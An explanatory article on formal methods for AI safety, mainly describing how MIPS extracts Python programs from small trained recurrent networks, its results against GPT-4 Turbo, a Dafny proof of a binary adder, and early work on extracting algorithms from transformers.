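Formal methods compete with other subjects for researchers' attention. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, and the organisers multiplied the two ratings for a score out of 25. Forecasting of AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70, and evaluations of cyber capabilities scored 19.13. The exact order means little, because the monitoring score came from nine ratings and the cyber score from only four,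 but it is clear enough that practical work generally did better than theory.

Public money has moved in a similar direction. The second version of the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), names secure software, secure hardware and critical physical infrastructure as the areas where AI should help build high-assurance systems. ARIA has kept some of the larger ambition, since it also hopes that verification will let organisations use autonomous control where safety is critical.

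*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA. Researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, among others, want to build the software that serves language models to users and prove strong correctness properties of it. When several customers send questions to the same GPU, a fault could let one customer see another's data, or an attacker could bring the service down for everyone. Both failures are fairly easy to state as properties of a program. ARIA's reasoning in its call for proposals, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's.

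A perfectly verified server will still deliver whatever the model writes, including instructions for making a weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with computer security, so they agree with these researchers about what to do first. The two sides disagree about whether the same methods will later produce an AI whose behaviour people can prove things about.

### Five points of disagreement

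The dispute comes down to five questions, and few people take the same side on all of them.

1. **Does extraction scale?** MIPS worked on networks that were tiny next to a language model. If Tegmark is right that only a small part of a large model's weights holds algorithms, a program extracted from the model could be short enough to prove things about. If a model's abilities come instead from millions of overlapping rules of thumb, the extracted program may be as unreadable as the weights.

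2. **Can anyone prove the network itself safe?** For large language models, Tegmark, Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds all think not. The PLDI speaker disagrees, although what counts as proof matters here, because a certified limit on a risk is easier to obtain than a proof that the harm is impossible.

3. **Can code match the network?** Tegmark and Omohundro think it can, and Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to stay ahead on some tasks. If those tasks are few, a law requiring proofs would cost little. If they include most of what people use chatbots for, the law would amount to giving up chatbots.

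4. **Can AI write the proofs?** This is the least contested question. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help, and Anthropic's 123 libraries are strong evidence that it can. What remains open is how large a program AI can verify, and whether it can help as much with specifications as with proofs.

5. **Can people specify safety?** Omohundro would specify narrow properties, such as that a key stays secret, and design systems around them. Dickson thinks that most of the dangers people worry about don't have this form. Misinformation is an example, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and it is hard to say what a program that blocked misinformation should do with it.

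## How MIPS turns a trained network into a Python program

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, needs recurrent networks whose memory takes discrete values. Whether extraction can scale to large models depends partly on this requirement. Michaud and colleagues wanted the rule that produces each value from the values before it, because a program consists of such rules. Other automated interpretability tools of the time labelled a network's units or identified which units influence others.

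Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small network until it does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its answers.
3. Find the separate states that its memory can be in, and label each state with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the rules for moving between states, and put them into a Python program.

People choose the task and generate the examples, and software does the rest. Each task takes one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers and produces another list. For binary addition, each training example contains two ten-bit numbers and their sum, with nothing about carrying.

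### Training the smallest network that works

Every network in the study has the same form:

```
h_i = f(h_(i-1), x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

Here x_i is the input at step i, h_i is the hidden state after that step, and y_i is the output. The function f updates the hidden state, and g computes the output from it. The hidden state starts at zero, and f and g stay the same at every step. Both are small neural networks whose last layer is linear, meaning it only multiplies by weights and adds. Any earlier layers also replace negative values with zero.

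These equations look a lot like a program with a loop. In Python, h would be the variables, f would be the lines that update them, and g would be the line that computes the output. MIPS has to find readable versions of f and g and work out what the numbers in h stand for.

A large network can do a simple task in a complicated way, so MIPS looks for the smallest one that works. Five numbers describe a network's shape: the size of the hidden state (up to 128), and the width (up to 256 units) and depth (up to three layers) of each of f and g. These limits allow about 75 million shapes.

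MIPS ranks the shapes from simplest to most complicated, first by the depth of g, then by the depth of f, then by the size of the hidden state, and last by the width of the layers. Each criterion matters only when the earlier ones are tied. A network with 100 hidden numbers and single-layer f and g therefore counts as simpler than a network with one hidden number and a two-layer f. MIPS presumably puts depth first because a single layer is a linear formula, which the later steps handle much better.

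The search starts at rank 65,536, the first shape whose hidden state holds two numbers, and trains five networks of that shape from different random starting weights. If none gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, the search moves to a rank about 19% higher and tries again. Once a network succeeds, the search repeatedly halves the remaining interval to find the lowest rank that works. This can miss a smaller network, because luck with the starting weights may let one shape succeed where a slightly larger one fails.

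A perfect score on one batch also doesn't prove correctness on every input, because two ten-bit numbers allow 2^20 (about a million) different additions and a batch covers at most a sixteenth of them.

A perfect score does not mean that the network's raw outputs are exact. For the OR of two bits, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, the search selected a network with no nonlinear layers, although no linear formula computes OR exactly. The formula 0.25 + 0.5 × (c + d) comes close enough. It gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 when none, one or both of the bits c and d are 1, and these round to the right answers of 0, 1 and 1. Michaud and colleagues list a test error of 0.0303 for this task, which is what their error formula, ½ log(1 + error²), gives when every answer is off by 0.25. So their accuracy figures must refer to rounded answers, and the later steps have to extract exact rules from approximate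 values.

The resulting networks are tiny. Of the 62 tasks, 16 needed only one hidden number, and the largest hidden state had 81. The smallest network for outputting the number k places back in the list had k + 1 hidden numbers, just enough to store the current number and the k before it. The network for binary addition has two hidden numbers, a two-layer f with four units in its first layer, and a linear g. If every unit has the usual constant term, this network has 33 adjustable numbers.

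### Why the weights look random

Even 33 numbers are hard to read, because many different sets of weights give the same answers. The answers stay the same if the weights around a unit are rescaled, as with the two-number sorter, or if the four units in f are put in any of their 24 possible orders along with their weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues such changes for most common kinds of layer, including those in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The same redundancy makes it harder to merge trained networks, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026).

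MIPS mainly exploits a redundancy in the hidden state. For example, a network that adds up the last two numbers could store the current number and the previous one separately. It could also store two mixtures of them, u and v:

| | Readable network | Scrambled network |
|---|---|---|
| First update | new previous = current | new u = u − v + 2x |
| Second update | new current = x | new v = u − v + x |
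| Output | current + previous | v |

Both updates use the old values on the right-hand side. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 4, both networks output 3, 8 and 9. They follow the same algorithm, because u is always twice the current number plus the previous one, and v is always the current number plus the previous one. The algorithm would be hard to recognise from the scrambled rules alone.

In general, if f is linear, the network can be written as

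```
f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b
g(h) = G(Uh + c)
```

where W, V and U are tables of weights (matrices), b and c are constants, and G is whatever g does after its first multiplication. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and store Ah instead of h. If W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab and U becomes UA⁻¹, the outputs stay exactly the same, because each A⁻¹ cancels the A before it. There are infinitely many such matrices. Training stops at any set of weights that works, so it has no reason to end at the readable one.

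### Five steps to a simpler network

MIPS tries to undo this scrambling with five steps, always in the same order.

The first is whitening, which rescales the hidden state so that its values spread equally in every direction. Without it, one hidden number might run into the thousands while another barely changes, and rounding errors would make the next calculation inaccurate. Whitening serves only to prevent these errors, and the next step undoes it.

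Next, MIPS looks for coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible. Ideally each would depend only on its own previous value, but some memories can't work that way. A network that remembers the previous number has to pass a value from one slot to the next. The Jordan normal form, a standard form for matrices, allows such handovers and otherwise keeps the numbers apart. In the scrambled example, the coordinates r = v and s = u − v do this. The rules become

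- new r = s + x
- new s = x
- output = r

Now s passes its value to r, and nothing except the output depends on r.

The new input x still enters the updates of both r and s. The Toeplitz step, named after a type of matrix whose entries are constant along each diagonal, fixes this with a change of coordinates that keeps W in Jordan normal form. Here it replaces r with t = r − s, so the rules become new t = s, new s = x and output = t + s. This is the readable network, with s as the current number and t as the previous one.

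De-biasing removes constants that don't affect the result. Suppose the network added 7 to t at every step and subtracted 7 in the output. Since t affects only the output, MIPS can move the added 7 into the output formula, where the two constants cancel.

Finally, quantization rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number, so 0.997 becomes 1. Unlike a change of coordinates, this alters the network slightly, but it usually brings the network closer to the exact rule that training had approximated.

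The Jordan step was the hardest to make reliable, because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the exact result. For example, suppose that at each step a memory's first slot receives the second number, and its second slot receives the first number times δ. If δ is exactly zero, the second number simply moves to the first slot. If δ is 0.0001, the exact calculation instead describes the memory as two separate numbers that shrink a hundredfold at every step, one of them changing sign each time. Training never produces an exact zero, so an exact calculation would almost always miss the simple move. Michaud and colleagues therefore wrote their own version, which treats two values as equal when they are within 0.7 of each other, and a value as zero when it is within 0.7 of zero. Such a coarse tolerance probably works because, in most of these tasks, the network either keeps a number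 in full or drops it.

The change of coordinates fits properly only when f is linear, as it was for 24 of the 62 tasks. For the others, including binary addition, MIPS ignores the nonlinear parts when it computes W. The simplification then helps less, which leaves more to do in the next step.

### Reading the hidden states

A finite state machine has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) gives the example of a machine that recognises repetitions of "ab". Reading an "a" moves it from its starting state to another state, and reading a "b" moves it back. People had been extracting such machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s.

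Any recurrent network is technically a finite state machine if its inputs come from a finite set and its input lists have limited length, but that machine may be huge. In binary addition, each step brings one of four pairs of bits, so there are about 1.4 million possible histories of up to ten steps, and the network could have a different hidden state for each. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from the trained adder, the points fell into four tight clusters.

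An experiment in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests why the states merge. A recurrent network learned to tell whether it had read an odd or even number of ones, and the researchers extracted its state machine throughout training. At first the machine had few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a tree with separate states for the different sequences in the training data. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states merged until a finite set remained, and the network began to answer correctly on all sequences. The proposed explanation relies on f and g being continuous. If two histories require the same answers and the network already gets one of them right, the quickest way to fix the other can be to move its hidden state closer to that of the first.

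Earlier extraction methods typically produced a list of states and the transitions between them. MIPS also tries to describe each state with a few variables, which matters for tasks with numbers. A machine that stores five numbers between 0 and 99 has ten billion possible states, but a program can store them in five variables.

If the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS can treat them as combinations of bits, so four clusters become 00, 01, 10 and 11. The clusters sometimes form a parallelogram, as they do for the adder, but at other times they look randomly placed, so their positions don't reliably show which label each should get. MIPS therefore tries every possible labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This quickly becomes impractical, because four clusters have 24 labellings, eight have 40,320 and sixteen have about 21 trillion.

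**Clusters as whole numbers.** When a network stores whole numbers, its hidden states usually form a regular grid, called a lattice, which is stretched, slanted and shifted. Some grid points may be missing because the training data never reached them. Michaud and colleagues illustrate the problem in one dimension with the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. So the points are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2:

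| Hidden value | Whole number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 |
| 3.2 | 2 | 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 |
| 6.2 | 4 | 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 |
| 7.7 | 5 | 1.5 × 5 + 0.2 |

MIPS can find the 1.5 even though the 3 is missing, because it uses Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. This method divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 6 and 4.5, the first remainder is 1.5, which divides 4.5 exactly.

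Real hidden states are noisy, so this procedure fails unless it has some tolerance. If the second point were 3.21 instead of 3.2, the first two gaps would be 1.51 and 2.99. Their remainders are 1.48, then 0.03, then 0.01, so the procedure would return a spacing of 0.01, which is correct but useless. MIPS treats remainders below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.1, it would stop at 1.48, close to the true spacing. It tries many thresholds and picks the lattice with the shortest description, which favours small whole numbers and a close fit to the points.

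A two-dimensional lattice has no single spacing, so MIPS works with areas. In the scrambled example, the pair (u, v) always equals the current number times (2, 1) plus the previous number times (1, 1). Any two steps between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of the smallest cell's area. For example, the steps (4, 2) and (1, 1) span an area of 2, and the smallest cell has an area of 1. The greatest common divisor of many such areas gives the size of the smallest cell. MIPS then combines the steps until they span a cell of that size, and shortens them where it can. In higher dimensions, the method is the same but uses volumes.

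If f is linear, MIPS can compute the lattice directly from the weights. In the scrambled example, a new input of 1 moves the hidden state by (2, 1). One step later its effect is (1, 1), and after that it is zero. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) are the directions of the lattice.

A lattice doesn't determine where zero is or which direction is positive. Multiplying 0, 1, 3 and 4 by 1.5 and adding 1.7 would fit the points in the table just as well. This explains some of the odd constants in the generated programs. The program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the result. This gives the right totals, but a programmer would normally just add the numbers.

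### From tables to formulas

Once every hidden state has a label, MIPS can write f and g as lookup tables. The table for f gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and the table for g gives the output for each state. Together they completely describe the algorithm for the states and inputs that MIPS has seen. Finally, MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, a task called symbolic regression.

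A table of bits can always be turned into a formula that lists every combination of inputs for which the answer is 1 and joins them with "or". MIPS also checks whether the order of the inputs matters. If it doesn't, the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1, and a formula based on their sum is usually much shorter. MIPS keeps the shortest formula it finds.

The generated program can still be clumsy. Computing the AND of two bits needs no memory, but the program for it uses two bits of memory, and one of its update rules joins six combinations with "or". The program is correct for every input. It is more complicated than necessary because MIPS described the network's states, and the network had more of them than the task required.

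For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula and rounds its coefficients. If no linear formula fits, it uses a brute-force search from AI Feynman, an earlier program by Tegmark's group that looks for formulas in data. The search combines variables and constants with ten operations, such as adding, multiplying, taking a remainder or an absolute value, and testing whether a value is zero. It tries every formula of up to six symbols and accepts one that fits 100 data points. If nothing fits in the time available, MIPS still produces a program, but with a placeholder formula that gives wrong answers.

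MIPS then puts the formulas into a ready-made Python template that contains the loop. Michaud and colleagues call the method search-free because training finds the algorithm, rather than a search through possible programs. That is true of the algorithm as a whole, but MIPS still searches for the network's shape, the labels and each formula. These searches are feasible because training has already split the problem into small pieces.

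### Binary addition from start to finish

Tegmark points out that binary addition works the way people learn to add in first grade, by going through the digits and sometimes carrying. The network reads one bit of each number at a time and must output one bit of the sum before reading the next pair. It starts with the lowest bits because carries move towards the higher digits.

The trained network's hidden states form four clusters, so MIPS reads them as two bits, a and b, and tries all 24 labellings. In the labelling that gives the shortest program, a is the output bit and b is the carry. If c and d are the two input bits, the generated update rules are:

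```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so the first rule gives 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The second gives 1 when at least two of them are. The output is simply a. Neither rule uses the old value of a, since the network has no further use for an output bit once it has produced it. Four clusters and four possible inputs make a table of 16 rows, but these rules reduce it to four:

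| How many of b, c and d are 1 | Output bit | Carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both bits start at 0. In binary, 3 is 11 and 1 is 01. To add them, the program reads 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on for the first number, and 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on for the second:

| Step | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Carry coming in | Output bit | Carry going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
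| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1 followed by zeros, lowest bit first. Written the usual way round, that is 100, which is 4.

Engineers call this algorithm a ripple-carry adder, because the carry ripples from each position to the next. The network learned it from examples alone. The generated program always runs for ten steps, the length of the training lists, and drops any carry left over at the end, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. The group's later proof in Dafny covers ten-bit addition, which wraps around in the same way. The two rules don't depend on the number ten, so a programmer could extend the program to longer numbers by changing the length of the loop.

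### The sum of the last five numbers

The adder's rules came out short because its memory consists of two bits. With whole numbers, the simplifying steps can make a much larger difference. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list and generated a program from it with and without those steps. Both programs use five variables and read each new number as x:

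| | Without simplifying | With simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

The simplified program is easy to follow. Each new number goes into a, the older ones move along one place, and the output is their sum. Its formulas contain 10 terms in total, compared with 22 in the other program.

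The unsimplified program does the same thing, but its variables are harder to interpret. After the first few inputs, d holds 483 minus the sum of the last five numbers, so the output is correct. a holds 198 minus the sum of the two numbers before the current one, and e holds the previous number plus the one four places back. A reader can work this out by tracing a few steps with letters in place of the inputs, but it takes a while, and very few people would guess it from the code.

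In the paper's preprint, Michaud and colleagues write that whitening made the Jordan calculation numerically stable, and that the Jordan step simplified how the variables update each other. The Toeplitz and de-biasing steps together reduced the number of places where x appears from two to one. Quantization allowed every variable to be stored as a whole number. Michaud and colleagues also credit the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps with shortening the output formula, but the formula is longer in the simplified program because the unsimplified network happened to keep the answer nearly ready in d.

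Some programs came out less clean, such as the published one for the sum of the last seven numbers, which still contains constants like 297 and 480. The simplifying steps made programs shorter, and sometimes MIPS found a working program only because of them. A light penalty on large weights during training sometimes helped too, because it aligned the lattice with the axes of the hidden state, making the whole numbers easier to read.

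## What MIPS solved, where it failed and what was proved

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks in the group's benchmark. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and kept only those that one of their recurrent networks had learned with 100% accuracy, because they wanted to test extraction and not the networks' ability to learn. Anyone starting from raw examples would first have to train a working network, and the score doesn't reflect that difficulty.

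They also favoured tasks involving majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values, which they expected their networks to learn more easily than other non-linear tasks. When several tasks were similar, such as summing the last two, three or four numbers, they kept at most six. They counted a task as solved only if the result was a Python program that got every answer right.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

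Michaud and colleagues gave the same 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. For each task the model received an input list and the matching output list, ten numbers long, from the network's training data. It had to find a formula connecting them, write the formula as Python and test the code on the same example. It had three attempts, and one success was enough. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks:

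| | MIPS solved | MIPS failed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo solved** | 19 | 11 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo failed** | 13 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved would be easy for most programmers. They include binary addition, the parity of all the bits so far, the difference between the last two numbers, and the position of an object falling under gravity.

Each network that MIPS analyzed was trained for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, so it processed at least 40 million examples, counting repeats, while GPT-4 Turbo was given one. But GPT-4 Turbo had already been trained on a huge amount of published code, and the networks started from random weights.

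Some of GPT-4 Turbo's results look like luck. It found the rule for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers, but not for the last two or three. It could add in base 6, but not in bases 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7.

Michaud and colleagues call the two methods highly complementary, which is true in the sense that the methods together solved 43 tasks. But if success with one method were unrelated to success with the other, they would have about 15 solved tasks in common, close to the actual 19. Michaud and colleagues add that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because language models can write code for much more complicated tasks.

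The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now mostly of historical interest. As late as February 2025, *InductionBench* (2025) reported that leading language models failed even the simplest class of its tasks, which ask for the rule that turns one string of symbols into another. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The puzzles use coloured grids instead of lists of numbers, so the tests differ, but a model that does this well on them could probably solve most of the 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed.

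Finding longer programs from examples is harder. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, tested six small open models on 1,114 Python functions of up to 74 lines. The models could see up to 30 examples and choose most of the inputs themselves, but the best result was about 42%. Frontier models would presumably do better.

Specialised tools can still compete with large language models on some kinds of program synthesis. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared such tools with GPT-5 in four areas, including the design of protocols for networks of computers. In each area the tools were faster than GPT-5 and solved more problems or about as many. However, GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, and MIPS was not among the tools.

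### Which tasks MIPS could not do

In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. Grouping the results this way shows a clear pattern:

| What MIPS had to find | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas for whole numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas for bits | 14 | 10 |
| Other formulas for whole numbers | 28 | 5 |
| Tasks outside its expected range | 2 | 0 |

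MIPS almost always succeeded when the rule was linear and usually succeeded when the rule worked on bits. It rarely succeeded when it had to use its brute-force solver to search for a formula. It failed on the minimum, the maximum and all three majority tasks, even though Michaud and colleagues had included these partly because they expected networks to learn them easily.

Some tasks add up a list and give the remainder after division. MIPS's success on these depended heavily on what the network happened to learn. For division by 3, MIPS found the rule `(b+a)%3`, where b is the new number and a is the previous result. A programmer could adapt this rule to division by 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 by changing one digit, but MIPS failed on all five. The smallest network the search found had one hidden number for division by 3 and 67 for division by 8.

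Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for failure. One is noise and non-linearity in the hidden states. In their example, the network must output the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. Its hidden states are close to a grid of whole numbers, but not close enough for MIPS to label all of them correctly, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong.

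MIPS accepts a formula only if it fits all 100 of the data points it checks, so one wrong value can make it reject the right formula. If 99 rows of a table fit |c| − |b| and one row is off by 1, a person would see the rule and ignore the exception, but MIPS would reject the formula. The formula is short enough for MIPS to find, since it takes five symbols and the search goes up to six. Michaud and colleagues think that training on a smaller range of numbers would probably help.

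The other reason is that a network may compute with continuous quantities. One of the majority tasks asks whether 0 or 1 has appeared more often so far. A programmer would keep a count that goes up for each 1 and down for each 0. A network could instead track something like the share of ones, which might go from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. These values are not evenly spaced, and the coarsest grid containing every such share for lists of up to ten bits has a spacing of 1/2,520. MIPS would need variables that can hold fractions, which it doesn't have.

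Some failures don't obviously fit either description. One task asks for the number of bits seen so far, modulo 2. Taken literally, the answer alternates between 1 and 0 whatever the input. The network was entirely linear, with one hidden number and zero test error, yet MIPS failed. This may be one of the cases that, according to Michaud and colleagues, failed "only just barely". They also report that varying the tolerance for recognising a grid between 0.01 and 0.1 did not change the results, so adjusting it would probably not fix many of these cases.

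### How small the networks were

The largest hidden state that MIPS turned into a working program had seven numbers, in a network that adds up the last seven numbers in its input. The largest in the benchmark had 81 numbers, in the network for dithering, which turns a row of pixels in 16 shades into black and white while keeping the total brightness about the same.

MIPS solved none of the five tasks that needed more than seven hidden numbers. But 25 of its 30 failures were on networks with five hidden numbers or fewer, often as small as those it handled, so making MIPS work on larger networks would not be enough.

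The companies behind the most capable models don't publish comparable figures, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights. It represents each word or word fragment with 16,384 numbers, which it updates in 126 successive layers. Those 16,384 numbers are about 200 times as many as in the largest hidden state in the benchmark and more than 2,300 times as many as in the largest that MIPS could handle. The full difference is larger still, because a transformer keeps such a set of numbers for every word fragment in the text, whereas a recurrent network has only one hidden state.

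### The proof for the adder

Michaud and colleagues formally verified one of the 32 programs, the binary adder. They translated the Python code into Dafny by hand, then added a specification and the intermediate claims Dafny needed to complete the proof.

The specification packs each input list into a ten-bit number, adds the two numbers with Dafny's built-in addition, and unpacks the sum into a list of bits, which the program's output must match exactly. This is a good specification because it defines addition without a carrying rule, so a mistake in the program's carrying rule could not also appear in the specification.

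As in the sorting example, the proof needs a claim that holds before every step of the loop. The main claim here is that the carry is 1 if at least one of the two input bits from the previous step was 1, unless exactly one of them was 1 and the output bit was also 1. In that case, the single 1 went into the output and left nothing to carry. Another claim describes every output bit so far in terms of the inputs and the previous output bit. Dafny checks that each step preserves both claims and that together they imply the specification.

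The Dafny code proves only that the program is equivalent to addition of ten-bit numbers, because it requires both input lists to have exactly ten bits. The paper's appendix describes the result this way, but the main text states that the proof shows the program correctly adds *any* binary numbers, not only those in the test set.

The difference matters because there are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers. An ordinary computer could run the Python program on all of them in seconds, which would establish as much about its answers as the proof does. For 64-bit numbers there are about 3 × 10^38 pairs, far too many to test, so only a proof could cover them all.

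A proof for every length would not be much harder. After k steps, let S and T be the values of the first k bits of each input, R the value of the output so far, and b the carry. The claim to prove is

```
S + T = R + b × 2^k
```

Before the first step all four are zero, so the claim holds. At each step, the program's two rules ensure that the old carry plus the two new input bits equals the output bit plus twice the new carry. Multiplying that equation by 2^k and adding it to the claim gives the same claim for k + 1. The program would only need to run for the length of the input and keep the last carry instead of dropping it. The published specification would also have to change, since it is built around ten-bit numbers.

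The Dafny code also differs slightly from the Python program that MIPS generated. It uses true and false instead of 0 and 1. The Python program stores each output bit in a variable and then adds it to a list, while the Dafny code writes the bit directly into an array and leaves the variable declared but unused. No proof connects the two versions, although they are short enough for a programmer to compare in a few minutes.

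### What connects the program to the network

The bigger gap is between the program and the network, because the Dafny proof covers the code and not the network's weights. If the trained adder network gave the wrong answer for one pair of numbers, the proof would still be valid, because the program would still add correctly.

The steps between the network and the program offer no guarantee either. MIPS rounds weights, treats a cloud of nearby hidden states as a single state, and builds its tables from observed states. These changes often make the program more exact than the network, but the program then computes a different function. The evidence for their agreement is that both gave the right answers on test data.

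In principle, running the network on all 1,048,576 pairs would settle the question for the adder. The group's test batch covered at most a sixteenth of them. Most of the whole-number tasks have far too many possible lists to check.

Examples alone can't prove that two programs are the same, and Chan and Cotterell point to a classic theorem from 1953 that rules out any general method for deciding whether two programs always behave alike. But agreement on a random sample does limit how often they can differ. Suppose that each candidate program has a probability p, chosen before the test, and that the test consists of N inputs drawn at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes the whole test has an error rate of at most

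```
(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N
```

The term with p is needed because a method that searches through more candidates is more likely to find a wrong one that passes by luck. For a program of 200 characters at eight bits each, a natural choice of p is 2^−1600. With 65,536 test inputs, the size of the group's test batch, the error rate is then at most 1.7% with 99.9% confidence. If the test inputs were not used to find the program, the term with p disappears and the limit falls to about 0.01%.

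That may be good enough for many uses, but it is much weaker than a proof. A program that differs from the network on one input in a million would pass a test of this size about 94% of the time. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test data, not to inputs an attacker chooses.

How much this matters depends on what the program is for. Tegmark proposes deploying the program instead of the network. If the task has a complete specification, as addition does, a proof that the program meets it is enough, even if the network was wrong. Nobody has a complete specification for translation or conversation. For those tasks, the main evidence that an extracted program works would be its similarity to the network, and a proof could cover only the properties that people had written down.

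The gap also limits extraction as a check on whether a network is trustworthy, another use that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. An extracted program could look harmless while the network behaves badly on rare inputs missing from the test data.

### What the group claimed and planned next

Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as a proof of principle. In the journal version, they conclude that turning black boxes into code automatically is "not entirely impossible" and call the work a modest first attempt. The results support that conclusion, since MIPS did turn trained networks into correct programs without anyone inspecting the weights.

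They also write that MIPS could discover new algorithms because it doesn't learn from human code. The benchmark provides little evidence for this, since every task MIPS solved has a simple, well-known solution.

The MIPS paper lists five directions for future work: better training and better recognition of whole-number grids, support for fractions and other kinds of data, methods for other types of network such as transformers, scaling to much larger networks, and automatic verification of the finished programs.

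Other researchers have since made some progress on fractions and transformers at a small scale. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from a small transformer designed for the purpose, including some that compute with continuous values. On the tasks they took from the MIPS benchmark, their method did about as well as MIPS, and it failed on three that MIPS also could not solve: dividing a binary number by 3, checking whether parentheses are balanced, and tracking an object in a magnetic field, where its program was right only 2% of the time. Because these failures occurred with a transformer, the difficulty is not limited to recurrent networks.

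## Extracting algorithms from transformers and language models

The MIT group published no successor to MIPS in 2025 or the first three months of 2026. None of Tegmark's papers listed through March 2026 in dblp, a computer science bibliography, extracts programs from networks larger than those in the MIPS benchmark. According to a summary of MIPS from IAIFI, the institute for AI and physics to which Tegmark belongs, the next challenge is larger transformers. The group has studied transformers since at least 2022, but mainly to learn how they represent and process information, without turning them into code.

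MIPS relies on a recurrent network having one memory and repeating the same update at every step, and transformers lack both features. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a separate hidden state for each one, and updates these states in a series of layers, each with its own weights. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's hidden state separately.

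A researcher can describe the mechanism a network uses, write a program that imitates the network, or prove that such a program meets a specification. The MIT group did all three for the binary adder. Most work on transformers only describes the mechanism. A few recent projects have also produced programs, but none of those discussed here has proved its programs correct.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

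Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and a colleague trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many of the trained networks had arranged the numbers in a circle, so that each number corresponded to an angle. Other researchers had already found a network that used such a circle to add the two angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, and attention heads can multiply. Zhong and colleagues' Model B, a standard one-layer transformer, used the Clock algorithm. In Model A they had fixed the attention at a constant value, so the network could not multiply in this way, but it still learned to give the right answers.

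Model A takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1, this gives:

| Sum | Answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 8 + 10 | 6 | 9 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | none | 0 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | none | 0 |

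Any midpoint on the line from 3 to 9 therefore gives the answer 6, unless it is exactly at the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm. It needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily.

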